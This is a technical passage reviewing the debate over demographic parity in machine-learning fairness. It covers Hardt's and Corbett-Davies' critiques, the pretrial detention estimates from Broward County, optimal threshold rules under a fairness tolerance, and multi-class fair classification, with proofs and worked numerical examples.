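Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity for two reasons, and they credit Dwork and colleagues with having argued the case first.

Their first complaint is that a firm can satisfy parity while choosing carelessly in one group. Hardt (2016), in the blog post *approaching fairness*, imagines a luxury hotel chain that shows a promotion to wealthy white people, who are likely to visit, and to an equal share of less affluent black people, who are not. This can happen unintentionally, because an advertiser with little data on a minority may be close to guessing which of its members would visit. Dwork and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a group so that their failure can justify discrimination later.

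Parity does allow all this, so passing a parity audit is weak evidence that a firm chose well. The objection is weaker against the best ε-fair classifier, because that rule accepts the people with the highest Bayes scores in each group. The problem returns when the model predicts poorly for one group, since a threshold can correct that group's acceptance rate but not the quality of the choices within it. Equalised odds handles this case better, because a firm that predicts badly for one group has to accept worse decisions for every group, which gives it a reason to collect better data.

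The second complaint is that parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. A tolerance reduces the cost in accuracy without removing it. Starting from perfect predictions, each changed decision is an error, and the cheapest course is to change decisions in the smaller group. The least possible error is then

min(π₁, π₋₁)·(|b₁ − b₋₁| − ε)

for any ε below the difference in base rates. With equal groups and base rates of 60% and 40%, that is 10% at exact parity and 5% at ε = 0.1. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) likewise treats the tolerance as something that practitioners can trade for accuracy.

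### When the labels are biased

Defenders of parity answer that a "perfect" predictor only reproduces the recorded labels. Foulds and Pan (2020), in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, say that the loss of accuracy is "by design" when unfair treatment has shaped those labels. They cite a program that St George's, a medical school in London, developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s to screen applicants. Its developers adjusted it until its scores correlated more than 90% with the selection panel's. By copying the panel, it reduced the chance that women and ethnic minorities would get an interview. A program that copied the panel's decisions perfectly would satisfy equalised odds, because those decisions are the labels, but a parity test would detect the difference in interview rates.

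Hardt and colleagues accept part of this. They advise developers to choose reliable target variables and warn that the measurement of the target may be biased. In his post, Hardt also concedes that parity is "not unreasonable" for some applications, though he calls it fundamentally flawed as a general measure. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examines the arguments of both papers and finds the case against parity "rather weak".

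The disagreement depends on why the recorded labels differ between groups. Hertweck and colleagues discuss an example from the fairness researcher Reuben Binns, in which women appear less likely than men to repay loans. One possible reason is that lenders allow men more delays before recording a missed payment. The labels are then wrong, and moving towards parity may make decisions more accurate about who would really repay. Another possible reason is that women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. If so, parity reduces real accuracy because the labels are correct, and the argument for it has to be based on the injustice of the circumstances.

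Hardt and colleagues construct two situations with identical joint distributions of label, group and score. In one, the most accurate score directly uses group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, it uses only a feature such as income, which predicts repayment and happens to differ between groups. An oblivious test, which uses only the joint distribution, gives the same result for both, so a developer needs information from outside the data to know which situation applies.

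Demographic parity can be the wrong remedy even when the labels are biased. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies two groups that truly deserve acceptance at the same rate, and corrupts the training data for the disadvantaged one. In the paper's first model, some of that group's positives are missing. Suppose the best rule accepts half of each group and makes no mistakes, and half of the disadvantaged group's positives are missing. The best rule then accepts only a third of that group's remaining cases, but still half of the other group's, so enforcing parity on those data rules it out. The best rule still satisfies equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among positives, because the missing positives are a random sample. Blum and Stangl prove that training under equal opportunity finds the best rule if the disadvantaged group is not too large and the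 labels are not too noisy.

Parity fails there because the developer measures acceptance rates on depleted data. Checking parity requires no labels, so the developer could measure the rates on an unfiltered sample of applicants instead. On that sample, the best rule accepts half of each group.

In the second model, some of the disadvantaged group's positives are labelled negative. Blum and Stangl report that parity falls short here too, but their assumptions suggest otherwise. False labels remove nobody from the data, so the best rule still accepts the same share of both groups. Under the condition in their equal opportunity theorem, it also makes the fewest errors on the mislabelled data of any rule with equal acceptance rates, so minimising error under parity would find it. This conclusion assumes that the groups truly deserve acceptance at equal rates, which critics and defenders of parity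 dispute.

When developers cannot settle whether a disparity is unjust, Foulds and Pan recommend reducing it if it is at least as likely to be unjust as not. They reason that a mistaken correction harms the advantaged group, which usually has more resources to bear the harm. To keep the loss of accuracy small, they suggest, as a rule of thumb, making the decisions as equal as possible while keeping accuracy above about 95% of its original level. This sets the minimum accuracy first, and the remaining gap depends on the data, the reverse of choosing ε. In the two-group example, the model's accuracy could fall from 64% to 60.8%, so the rule allows exact parity, which has 62% accuracy.

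## 2017 to 2018: how much accuracy each tolerance costs

Hardt and colleagues had shown that the best rule under parity needs only the score and the group, but they had not worked out where each group's threshold should lie or how the loss of accuracy changes with the tolerance. Two papers took up these questions. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) dealt with exact parity and estimated the resulting loss in decisions about jailing people before trial. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) allowed partial parity and studied how the loss changes over the whole range from no constraint to full equality.

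### One threshold for each group

A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial has to weigh the crime that detention may prevent against the harm of jailing someone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues measure both in units of violent crimes prevented. If p is the probability that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the harm of detaining one person, then detention has an average net benefit of p − c. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c, whatever their race.

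Under exact parity, the best rule has a separate threshold for each group. The argument is short:

1. A rule that satisfies parity detains the same share α of every group.
2. A given α fixes the total cost of detention, so the rule can improve only by detaining more of the people who would offend. It does this best by taking the riskiest share α of each group, which means one threshold per group.
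3. As α grows, each additional detainee is less risky than the one before. The benefit therefore grows more and more slowly while the cost grows steadily, and exactly one value of α is best.

The theorem assumes that risk varies continuously, with no cluster of people at a single value.

The two thresholds t₁ and t₋₁ have to balance around c. At the best α, the last people detained have an average risk of c across the population, because otherwise detaining slightly more or slightly fewer people in both groups would be an improvement. So

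π₁t₁ + π₋₁t₋₁ = c,

and unless the thresholds coincide, one is above c and the other below it. As an illustration, Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a rule that detains black defendants from a risk of 0.2 and white defendants from 0.1. A black defendant with a risk of 0.15 goes home and a white defendant with the same risk goes to jail. They point out that a single threshold satisfies a different idea of equality, that everybody faces the same standard, and that parity conflicts with it.

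### The cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the size of the conflict using data that the news organisation ProPublica compiled from Broward County, Florida. The data cover 3,377 black and white defendants with scores from COMPAS, a tool that rates the risk of violent crime from 1 to 10. The researchers trained their own risk model on the same defendants, without using race, and it predicted slightly better than COMPAS. They then set thresholds to detain 30% of defendants, the share COMPAS rated medium or high risk.

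With a single threshold for everyone, the rule detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants, a parity gap of 0.22. The alternatives in the table detain the same total number of people but satisfy a fairness constraint. A "low-risk" detainee is someone the single threshold would have released.

| Constraint | Low-risk share of detainees | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
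|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not offend | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

Seventeen percent of the detainees is about 5% of all defendants. Enforcing parity therefore means jailing that many people who would be released under the single threshold, and releasing an equal number who would be jailed under it.

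Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the 9% from past records, counting a defendant as violent if the police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. They acknowledge that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could distort such data, though they think the problem is smaller for violent crime than for minor offences. If arrests do overstate the risk that black defendants pose, the true figure is below 9%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also warn that US courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to thresholds that differ by race.

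The scores themselves may also be unfair. Suppose 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a decision-maker detains anyone with a risk above 30%. For black defendants, he uses past arrests to separate people with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. For white defendants, he ignores past arrests and similar information and gives everyone a score of 20%. Each score is accurate on average for the people who receive it, and the threshold is the same for both groups, but he detains some black defendants and no white defendants. Calculations of the accuracy lost to parity take the scores as given, so they cannot detect this.

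The Broward County estimates are for exact parity only. Corbett-Davies and colleagues remark that threshold rules are still best when a constraint holds only approximately, but they do not say where to set the thresholds. By the mixing argument from the credit-scoring study, the best rule with a tolerance of 0.11, half the gap under a single threshold, increases violent crime by at most about 4.5%.

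### Charging for the gap

Menon and Williamson knew of no earlier work on the best classifier under approximate fairness. They combine error and unfairness in one objective, a Lagrangian, which adds β times the parity gap to the classifier's error. The multiplier β sets how much weight unfairness gets.

To find the best rule, suppose the Bayes classifier accepts group 1 more often than group −1, and let g be the probability that a rule accepts a given person.

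1. Accepting a person with score p instead of rejecting them adds (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p expected errors.
2. Accepting a person in group 1 widens the gap, and accepting a person in group −1 narrows it. The effect is larger in a small group, where each person makes up more of the group's rate. Relative to the whole population, the change in the gap is s/π_s.
3. With a charge of β for the gap, the total cost of accepting the person is (1 − 2p) + sβ/π_s.
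4. The rule should accept whenever this total is negative, which means whenever

p > 1/2 + sβ/(2π_s).

The favoured group's threshold goes up and the other group's goes down. If the two kinds of mistake are weighted differently, the break-even threshold replaces 1/2, and the shifts are still inversely proportional to the groups' sizes.

The rule also solves the original problem, which sets a limit on the gap instead of a charge. Choose β so that the rule's gap is exactly ε, and compare the rule g with any other ε-fair classifier h. Since g minimises the combined objective,

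error(g) + β·ε ≤ error(h) + β·gap(h) ≤ error(h) + β·ε,

where gap(h) is group 1's acceptance rate minus group −1's. Subtracting β·ε from both ends leaves error(g) ≤ error(h). Finding the right β is easy because the gap never grows as β grows. A computer can try a value, see whether the gap is too wide or too narrow, and halve the range of candidates each time.

Menon and Williamson instead wrote the thresholds in terms of λ, the distance between them. For demographic parity, the thresholds are 1/2 + λπ₋₁ for group 1 and 1/2 − λπ₁ for group −1, where π₁ and π₋₁ are the groups' shares. The two versions agree when λ = β/(2π₁π₋₁). The user sets λ and then checks what gap results.

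Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, stated the rule with the tolerance as the input. If the Bayes classifier already has a gap of at most ε, β is zero and the classifier stays the same. Otherwise β is the value that brings the gap down to ε, with random draws for ties. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) replaced this manuscript and also covers other fairness criteria. The divisor in its Corollary 4.3 is misprinted as π_s instead of 2π_s, which would move both thresholds twice as far as they should go.

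Under exact parity with more than two groups, Zeng and colleagues prove that each group a has a threshold of 1/2 + t_a/(2π_a), where the numbers t_a add up to zero. The average of the thresholds, weighted by group size, is therefore still 1/2. This is the same balance as in the detention problem, and with two groups it holds at every tolerance. (Menon and Williamson also have a rule for classifiers that cannot see the group, and work from 2021 on extends the two-label formula to many labels.)

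### Why the shift depends on group size

The formula makes more sense as a statement about prices. Suppose the gap has to shrink by 0.01. One way is to reject another 1% of group 1, taking people right at the threshold t₁. Each rejection adds 2t₁ − 1 expected errors, and 1% of group 1 is 0.01·π₁ of the population, so the cost is 0.01·π₁·(2t₁ − 1). The other way is to accept another 1% of group −1, which costs 0.01·π₋₁·(1 − 2t₋₁). If one way were cheaper, the rule could use more of it and less of the other. At the best rule the two prices are therefore equal:

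π₁·(2t₁ − 1) = π₋₁·(1 − 2t₋₁) = β.

Solving for the thresholds gives the same formula. A 1% change in a small group's rate affects few people, so the rule can reverse much clearer decisions there than in a larger group.

Closing the gap by 0.01 never requires changing more than 1% of the decisions in the smaller group, and each changed decision adds at most one error, so β is at most the smaller group's share of the population. With a 10% minority, tightening the tolerance by one percentage point lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Perfect predictions reach this limit, because every changed decision is then an error. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) prove in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* that a search for β can stop at the larger group's share, but by the argument above it can stop at the smaller group's share.

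### The shape of the curve

The accuracy-parity curve is flat where the Bayes classifier already meets the tolerance. Menon and Williamson show that this flat part is longer when the label and the group are less related. In one of their examples, a feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the label is 1 when x is above 0, and group 1 is everyone with x above a threshold t. If t = 0, label and group are identical, so the perfect predictor has a parity gap of 1 and any tolerance below 1 lowers accuracy. If t = 0.5, everyone in group 1 has label 1, but so does a third of the other group. The gap is then 2/3, and any tolerance of at least 2/3 leaves accuracy unchanged.

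When several people have a score of exactly 1/2, more than one classifier makes the fewest errors, and these classifiers can have different gaps. Any tolerance at or above the smallest of these gaps then causes no loss of accuracy.

Once the tolerance is small enough to raise the error, each further reduction of the same size raises it by at least as much as the last, so the curve is convex. Menon and Williamson prove this by taking the best rules for two tolerances and flipping a coin for each person to decide which rule applies. The mixture's error is the average of the two errors, and its gap is at most the average of the two tolerances. The best rule for that average tolerance does at least as well, so the curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points.

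They caution that this proof does not cover the ratio that the four-fifths rule uses. Choosing between two rules by coin flip averages their acceptance rates, but not the ratios of those rates between groups. Suppose one rule accepts 90% of group 1 and 9% of group −1, a ratio of 0.1, and another accepts 10% and 9%, a ratio of 0.9. An even mixture accepts 50% and 9%, so its ratio is 0.18, well below the average of 0.5.

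The multiplier is the slope of the curve, which is why it works as a price. The inequality that proved the rule optimal also shows that a classifier h with any other gap satisfies

error(h) ≥ error(g) + β·(ε − gap(h)).

So reducing the tolerance by a small amount raises the error by at least β times that amount, and widening it by the same amount lowers the error by at most β times that amount. An organisation that knows the error and β at its current tolerance can calculate a lower limit on the error at every other tolerance.

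Menon and Williamson stress that this trade-off is inherent to the problem, whichever technique is used. Better features or more informative scores can still lower the curve because they change the problem.

### The uniform-score population, solved

In the uniform-score population, scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group 1 and from 0 to 0.8 in group −1. With equal groups, π_s = 1/2, so the thresholds are 0.5 + β and 0.5 − β. Group 1's acceptance rate is then 0.625 − 1.25β and group −1's is 0.375 + 1.25β, and the gap is 0.25 − 2.5β. Setting it equal to ε gives

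β = 0.4·(0.25 − ε).

Moving a threshold a distance β away from 1/2 changes the decisions of everyone in between. At a distance u from 1/2, each changed decision adds 2u errors, and each group has 1.25 times du of its members in a strip of width du. Adding up from 0 to β gives 1.25β² in each group, so

extra error = 1.25β² = 0.2·(0.25 − ε)².

| Tolerance ε | Price β | Thresholds, group 1 and group −1 | Acceptance rates | Error |
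|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 28.75% |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 60% and 40% | 28.80% |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.56 and 0.44 | 55% and 45% | 29.20% |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.58 and 0.42 | 52.5% and 47.5% | 29.55% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 50% and 50% | 30.00% |

The extra error is 0.45 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 1.25 points at exact parity. Reducing the gap from 0.25 to 0.20 adds 0.05 points, and reducing it from 0.05 to zero adds nine times as much. The first decisions to change add little error because they affect people with scores close to 1/2, for whom either decision is almost equally likely to be right.

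The slope of the error curve at one tolerance gives a lower bound on the error at others. At ε = 0.1, the best rule has an error of 29.20%, and error falls by 0.06 percentage points for each 0.01 of added tolerance. Exact parity must therefore have an error of at least 29.20% + 0.60% = 29.80%, and its actual error is 30%. Mixing the Bayes classifier with the parity rule is worse than using the best rule for the same gap. Applying each to half the people gives a gap of 0.125 and an error of 29.38%, compared with 29.06% for the best rule at that tolerance.

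Not every curve bends this much. In the earlier example with only two possible scores, the accuracy lost per unit of tolerance stayed at 0.1 as the tolerance tightened, because every changed decision involved people with the same score. Zeng and colleagues calculated the exact curve for an artificial population with bell-shaped features. The best possible accuracy is 75.3% at a tolerance of 0.3, 74.6% at 0.2, 73.6% at 0.1 and 72.7% at exact parity, so the successive losses are 0.7, 1.0 and 0.9 points. Convexity means the rate of loss cannot fall as the tolerance tightens, so the drop from 1.0 to 0.9 must come from rounding, and the curve is close to a straight line between 0.2 and exact parity. In this example, a tolerance of 0.1 does not avoid most of the accuracy loss from exact parity.

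### When one group is much larger

Suppose instead that group 1 makes up 90% of the same population. The thresholds for exact parity are then 0.52 for group 1 and 0.32 for group −1, and β is 0.036, compared with 0.1 for equal groups. Tightening the tolerance reduces accuracy less here because the rule can close most of the gap by changing the decisions of a few people.

| Rule | Thresholds, group 1 and group −1 | Acceptance rates | Error in group 1 | Error in group −1 | Overall error |
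|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.50 and 0.50 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 28.75% | 28.75% | 28.75% |
| Best rule for ε = 0.1 | 0.512 and 0.392 | 61% and 51% | 28.77% | 30.21% | 28.91% |
| Best rule for exact parity | 0.52 and 0.32 | 60% and 60% | 28.80% | 32.80% | 29.20% |
| Equal shifts, exact parity | 0.60 and 0.40 | 50% and 50% | 30.00% | 30.00% | 30.00% |

Accuracy falls by only 0.45 points overall, but by about 4 points in the small group and 0.05 in the large group. In a population of 10,000, the rule changes 225 decisions in each group. In group 1, which has 9,000 people, it rejects 225 with scores just above 1/2, adding between four and five errors. In group −1, which has 1,000 people, it accepts 225 with scores from 0.32 to 0.5. About 133 of them have a true label of 0, so accepting all 225 adds a net of about 40 errors.

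Equal shifts, as in the reject-option rule of Kamiran, Karim and Zhang, reduce accuracy by 1.25 points overall, nearly three times as much. But they divide the loss equally, so the small group's error rises by 1.25 points instead of 4. "Best" in this theory means the fewest errors in total, without limiting how many fall on one group. A lender who cares about the quality of its decisions for minority applicants might reasonably prefer equal shifts or accept a wider gap, since a tolerance of 0.1 reduces the small group's loss from 4 points to about 1.5.

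The direction of the change also depends on which group is small. If the favoured group, group 1, were the 10% minority, the best rule would raise its threshold to 0.68 and lower the other group's only to 0.48. Group 1's acceptance rate would fall from 62.5% to 40%, and the majority's would rise from 37.5% to 40%. The overall loss would still be 0.45 points, but the minority would bear most of it through rejections. A mistaken acceptance may harm the person if it is a loan they cannot repay, but probably doesn't if it is a job interview.

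### Where the scores lie

Group sizes determine how far each threshold moves for a given penalty on the parity gap. The size of the penalty needed depends on how many people have scores near the thresholds. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) gives a formula for the accuracy an organisation regains when it loosens its tolerance from zero to ε. The gain is the sum of |2p − 1| over everyone whose decision changes, divided by the size of the population. In the uniform-score population with equal groups, moving from exact parity to ε = 0.1 changes the decisions of 5% of each group. Their scores are on average 0.08 away from 1/2, so |2p − 1| averages 0.16. The gain is 0.05 × 0.16, or 0.8 percentage points, which matches the table.

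Sakata and Fukuchi conclude that trade-offs are more efficient when scores cluster near the thresholds for exact parity, since each changed decision then regains more accuracy, and they trained models to produce such scores. The formula alone does not establish this conclusion, because exact parity also adds more error when scores are clustered this way. Suppose that everyone in group 1 with a score between 0.5 and 0.6 had 0.59 instead, and everyone in group −1 between 0.4 and 0.5 had 0.41. The error without a constraint would fall from 28.75% to 28.25%, because these people would be easier to classify. Exact parity would then add 2.25 points of error instead of 1.25, raising its total error from 30% to 30.5%. The clustered population has lower error than the original at a tolerance of 0.2 but higher error at 0.1.

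Their method scored higher than thresholds on an ordinary model, on a summary measure of the whole curve, in experiments with the Adult income data, the COMPAS data and two sets of face images. Part of the improvement may come from something other than the clustering, such as better features from the extra training.

### Estimating the curve

A developer can use the theory to judge how far an existing classifier is from the best one. Sharma and colleagues estimate the curve from a list of scores and groups, without using features or training a fair classifier. They use one part of the list to estimate the group shares, which give the thresholds for a chosen β. They use the other part to estimate the gap and, from the scores, the error. Repeating this for other values of β traces the curve.

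Sharma and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known probabilities, on images with scores averaged from many people's labels, and on the Adult data with scores from a logistic regression. The estimated curve was below those of three of the four existing methods they compared it with throughout, as a lower limit should be. The fourth, MIFPO, often produced an even lower curve for demographic parity. They attribute this to its objective, which is a bound that real classifiers may not be able to reach. Several of the methods also made more errors than the Bayes classifier even when the fairness constraint was too loose to matter, so some of the errors that seemed to come from the constraint came from poor classification.

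The proofs assume that scores equal the true probabilities and that β is chosen in advance, whereas the algorithm picks its values of β from the data. Sharma and colleagues suggest a fixed list of values as one remedy. The assumption about scores matters more in practice. Suppose a model gives everybody a score of 0.9 or 0.1 but its predictions are right only 80% of the time. Without a constraint, the method would estimate an error of 10%, when the model's real error is 20%. The estimated curve can therefore be too low if the model is overconfident. It can also be too high if a better model could separate people more accurately.

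## 2021 to 2024: the optimal classifier within a tolerance for many classes

With two labels, the best ε-fair rule moves one threshold per group. With three or more, a rule that stops giving label 1 to some people has to give them another label, which changes that label's rates too. Denis and colleagues solved this problem with a rule that raises or lowers a person's probability for each label by an amount that depends on the label and the group, then picks the label with the highest result.

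### A precursor for equal opportunity

The method of proof comes from *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* by Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), a 2019 conference paper on classification with two labels. Hardt and colleagues had shown that the best rule under equal opportunity depends only on the Bayes score and the group. Chzhen and colleagues added the missing formula for the thresholds.

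Accepting a person with score p adds 1 − 2p expected errors. It raises the group's true positive rate only if the person's label is 1, so the effect on that rate is proportional to p. If θ is the charge for the difference between the groups' true positive rates, the best rule accepts when

p·(2 − sθ/(π_s b_s)) ≥ 1,

where b_s is the group's base rate, as before. Under demographic parity the charge shifts the threshold by a fixed amount, whereas here it rescales the score. In the uniform-score population, the value that equalises the true positive rates is θ ≈ 0.066. It gives thresholds of 0.562 for group 1 and 0.429 for group −1, and both groups then have a true positive rate of 71%.

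Denis and Hebiri, two of the five researchers on that paper, then worked with Romuald Elie and François Hu on demographic parity with any number of labels. In the first version of their preprint, from September 2021, they covered only exact parity and measured the gap by the sum of the differences over labels, which they called more informative than the maximum. In a later version, they added the tolerance and switched to the maximum.

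### Why the constraint applies to the decision

Another approach, used in earlier work on one type of classifier, is to try to equalise the distribution of each label's score across the groups and then pick the label with the largest score. Denis and colleagues rejected it because the decision depends on which score is largest, not on any score by itself.

Equalising the scores one by one does not even guarantee parity. Suppose each group consists of three equally large types of people, with these probabilities for labels 1, 2 and 3:

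| Type | Group 1 | Most probable | Group −1 | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48, 0.27, 0.25 | 1 | 0.32, 0.43, 0.25 | 2 |
| B | 0.40, 0.43, 0.17 | 2 | 0.40, 0.27, 0.33 | 1 |
| C | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 | 2 | 0.48, 0.35, 0.17 | 1 |

In both groups, the probability of label 1 is 0.48 for a third of people, 0.40 for another third and 0.32 for the rest. The probabilities of labels 2 and 3 also have the same distributions in the two groups. Yet the Bayes classifier gives label 1 to a third of group 1 and two thirds of group −1.

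### The theorem

Write D_k for the signed gap on label k, the share of group 1 that gets the label minus the share of group −1 that does. A classifier is ε-fair if −ε ≤ D_k ≤ ε for every label. That makes two limits per label, and each limit gets a multiplier that is zero or positive: λ_k⁽¹⁾ for the upper limit and λ_k⁽²⁾ for the lower one. The multipliers enter the dual function

H(λ⁽¹⁾, λ⁽²⁾) = Σ_s E[ max_k ( π_s p_k(X, s) − s(λ_k⁽¹⁾ − λ_k⁽²⁾) ) | s ] + ε Σ_k (λ_k⁽¹⁾ + λ_k⁽²⁾),

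where the expectation is an average over the people in group s.

The theorem assumes that the difference p_k − p_j between any two labels' probabilities varies continuously within each group, so that no single value of it belongs to a sizeable share of people. Take the non-negative multipliers that minimise H. Then the rule

g(x, s) = arg max_k [ π_s p_k(x, s) − s(λ_k⁽¹⁾ − λ_k⁽²⁾) ]

is ε-fair, and no other ε-fair classifier makes fewer errors.

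Only the net shift λ_k = λ_k⁽¹⁾ − λ_k⁽²⁾ affects the decision. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification and regression* (Denis, 2025) divides the quantity to maximise by π_s, which gives p_k − sλ_k/π_s. Each probability therefore moves further in the smaller group. With two labels, this is the threshold rule of Menon and Williamson, and β is the difference between the two labels' net shifts.

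### The proof

1. Form the Lagrangian, which adds a charge for each limit to the error:

   L(g) = error(g) + Σ_k λ_k⁽¹⁾(D_k − ε) + Σ_k λ_k⁽²⁾(−D_k − ε).

If g is ε-fair, neither bracket is positive, so L(g) is at most error(g).
2. The error is 1 minus the probability of a correct decision. Giving label k to a person in group s therefore lowers L by π_s p_k(x, s) − sλ_k, multiplied by the person's weight in the group's average. Each person's decision can now be made separately, so the classifier with the lowest L gives each person the label with the largest value of this expression. This is the rule in the theorem, and its L equals 1 − H.
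3. For any non-negative multipliers, 1 − H is thus a lower bound on the error of every ε-fair classifier. The smallest H gives the tightest bound. When ε is above zero, this minimum exists because H is continuous and grows without limit as the multipliers grow. It is also easy to find because H is convex, since its first part is an average of maxima of linear functions and its second part is linear.
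4. The slope of H in λ_k⁽¹⁾ is ε − D_k, and its slope in λ_k⁽²⁾ is ε + D_k, where D_k is the gap of the rule with the current multipliers. At the minimum, the slope must be zero for a positive multiplier and cannot be negative for a multiplier of zero. So if λ_k⁽¹⁾ is positive, D_k = ε, and if λ_k⁽²⁾ is positive, D_k = −ε. The two multipliers cannot both be positive. If both are zero, D_k lies between −ε and ε.
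5. The rule is therefore ε-fair. In L, each product of a multiplier and its bracket is zero, because one of the two is zero. The rule's error therefore equals 1 − H, the lower bound for all ε-fair classifiers.

Denis and colleagues treat exact parity separately. At ε = 0 the second part of H is zero, so H depends only on the net shifts, which can take either sign. Adding the same constant to every label's shift then changes neither H nor the decisions, so the best shifts are not unique.

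### The gap is either untouched or exactly ε

The fourth step of the proof implies that the best rule corrects no more than the tolerance requires. If every multiplier is zero, the rule is the Bayes classifier, which must then be ε-fair. If any label's multiplier is positive, that label's gap is exactly ε and no label's gap is larger, so the parity gap equals ε.

The multipliers also give the slope of the accuracy-parity curve. The least error at tolerance ε is 1 minus the minimum of H, and H includes ε times the sum of the multipliers. Widening the tolerance slightly therefore reduces the error at a rate of Σ_k (λ_k⁽¹⁾ + λ_k⁽²⁾). In the two-label case, the single multiplier β gave this rate.

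### One person in each group

Suppose the groups are equally large, so π_s = 1/2, and the net shifts for labels 1, 2 and 3 are 0.04, −0.02 and 0. A person has probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for the three labels. The rule compares these values:

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the probability | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.125 | |
| If the person is in group 1 | 0.160 | 0.195 | 0.125 | label 2 |
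| If the person is in group −1 | 0.240 | 0.155 | 0.125 | label 1 |

Label 1 has a positive shift because group 1 would otherwise get it too often, and label 2 has a negative shift because group −1 would otherwise get it too often. The member of group 1 gets label 2 although label 1 is more probable, which adds 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 expected errors.

The shifts also limit how large a lead the rule will overturn. In group 1, it replaces label 1 with label 2 only if label 1 leads by less than (λ₁ − λ₂)/π₁ = 0.06/0.5 = 0.12. A person with probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 would keep label 1 in either group. The slope of the curve is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, so widening the tolerance by one percentage point would prevent about six errors per 10,000 decisions.

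### Which limits bind

Label 3 has a shift of zero in that example, and with three labels at least one must stay strictly inside its limits when ε is above zero. Everybody gets exactly one label, so each group's rates add up to 1 and the signed gaps between the groups add up to zero. If all three gaps were at a limit, each would be ε or −ε, and their sum would be ±ε or ±3ε, not zero. If two gaps are at their limits, one must be ε and the other −ε, so both groups get the third label at the same rate.

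The same argument works for any odd number of labels. With an even number, such as two, every label can be at a limit, half at ε and half at −ε.

One limit can also bind alone. For example, a school system might sort pupils from two equally large groups into advanced (label 1), standard (label 2) and support (label 3) classes. Half of each group could belong only in advanced or standard, and the other half only in standard or support. The probability of the label other than "standard" is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in both halves of one group and from 0 to 0.8 in both halves of the other.

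In the first version of the example, group 1 has the higher probabilities of "advanced" and group −1 has the higher probabilities of "support". In the second version, group 1 has the higher probabilities of both. The table shows the best rule at ε = 0.1.

| | Group 1 ahead on advanced, behind on support | Group 1 ahead on both |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps of the Bayes classifier | 0.125, 0, −0.125 | 0.125, −0.25, 0.125 |
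| Net shifts | 0.02, 0, −0.02 | 0, −0.06, 0 |
| Gaps of the best rule | 0.10, 0, −0.10 | 0.05, −0.10, 0.05 |
| Error, before and after | 28.75%, 28.80% | 28.75%, 29.20% |
| Slope of the curve | 0.04 | 0.06 |

In the first version, two limits bind, each with a multiplier of 0.02. In the second, only the limit on standard classes binds. Raising the score of that label slightly in group 1 and lowering it slightly in group −1 changes decisions at both borders, so the gaps for the other two labels shrink to half the tolerance without any shift in their scores.

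Anyone can use the bound from the third step of the proof to check how close a proposed solution is to the best one. Suppose a programmer working on the second version stops the search too early, at a shift of −0.05 instead of −0.06. The bound is then 29.19%, which is 0.01 points below the true minimum of 29.20%. If a classifier meets the tolerance with an error of 29.25%, the programmer knows that its error is at most 0.06 points above the minimum, even without the exact multipliers.

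### What happens when people tie

Step 4 uses the slope of H, which is well defined only if hardly anyone is exactly tied between two labels. The continuity assumption ensures this by requiring the differences between label probabilities to vary continuously. With two labels, this is equivalent to the condition that Chzhen and colleagues had used, that each probability varies continuously, but with three or more labels the conditions differ. Suppose a model always gives labels 1 and 2 the same probability u and label 3 the rest, and u varies smoothly between people. Each probability then varies continuously, but everyone is tied between labels 1 and 2, so the assumption fails.

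Ties are common in practice. In the yes-or-no example from the section on randomised thresholds, 70% of group −1 ties at the best threshold for ε = 0.1, and accepting all or none of them makes the demographic parity gap larger than the tolerance.

*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) removed the continuity assumption. It studies labels that come from the votes of several annotators. Five annotators who each vote yes or no can produce only 32 patterns of votes, so with no other information about a case, the probability that its true label is yes can take at most 32 values in each group.

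For two labels, Singer and colleagues' theorem keeps the same thresholds as before and adds a probability of acceptance for people exactly at the threshold. This probability makes the gap equal ε whenever the multiplier is not zero. In the yes-or-no example, it is one in seven for group −1's predicted negatives, which matches the solution of Hardt and colleagues' linear programme. Singer and colleagues also extend the result to many labels. Because they drop the assumption, their classifier is randomised.

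Denis and colleagues keep the assumption, and when they estimate the rule from data, they add a tiny random number to each score to break ties. This also decides tied cases by chance, although the formula itself contains no random draw.

### More than two groups

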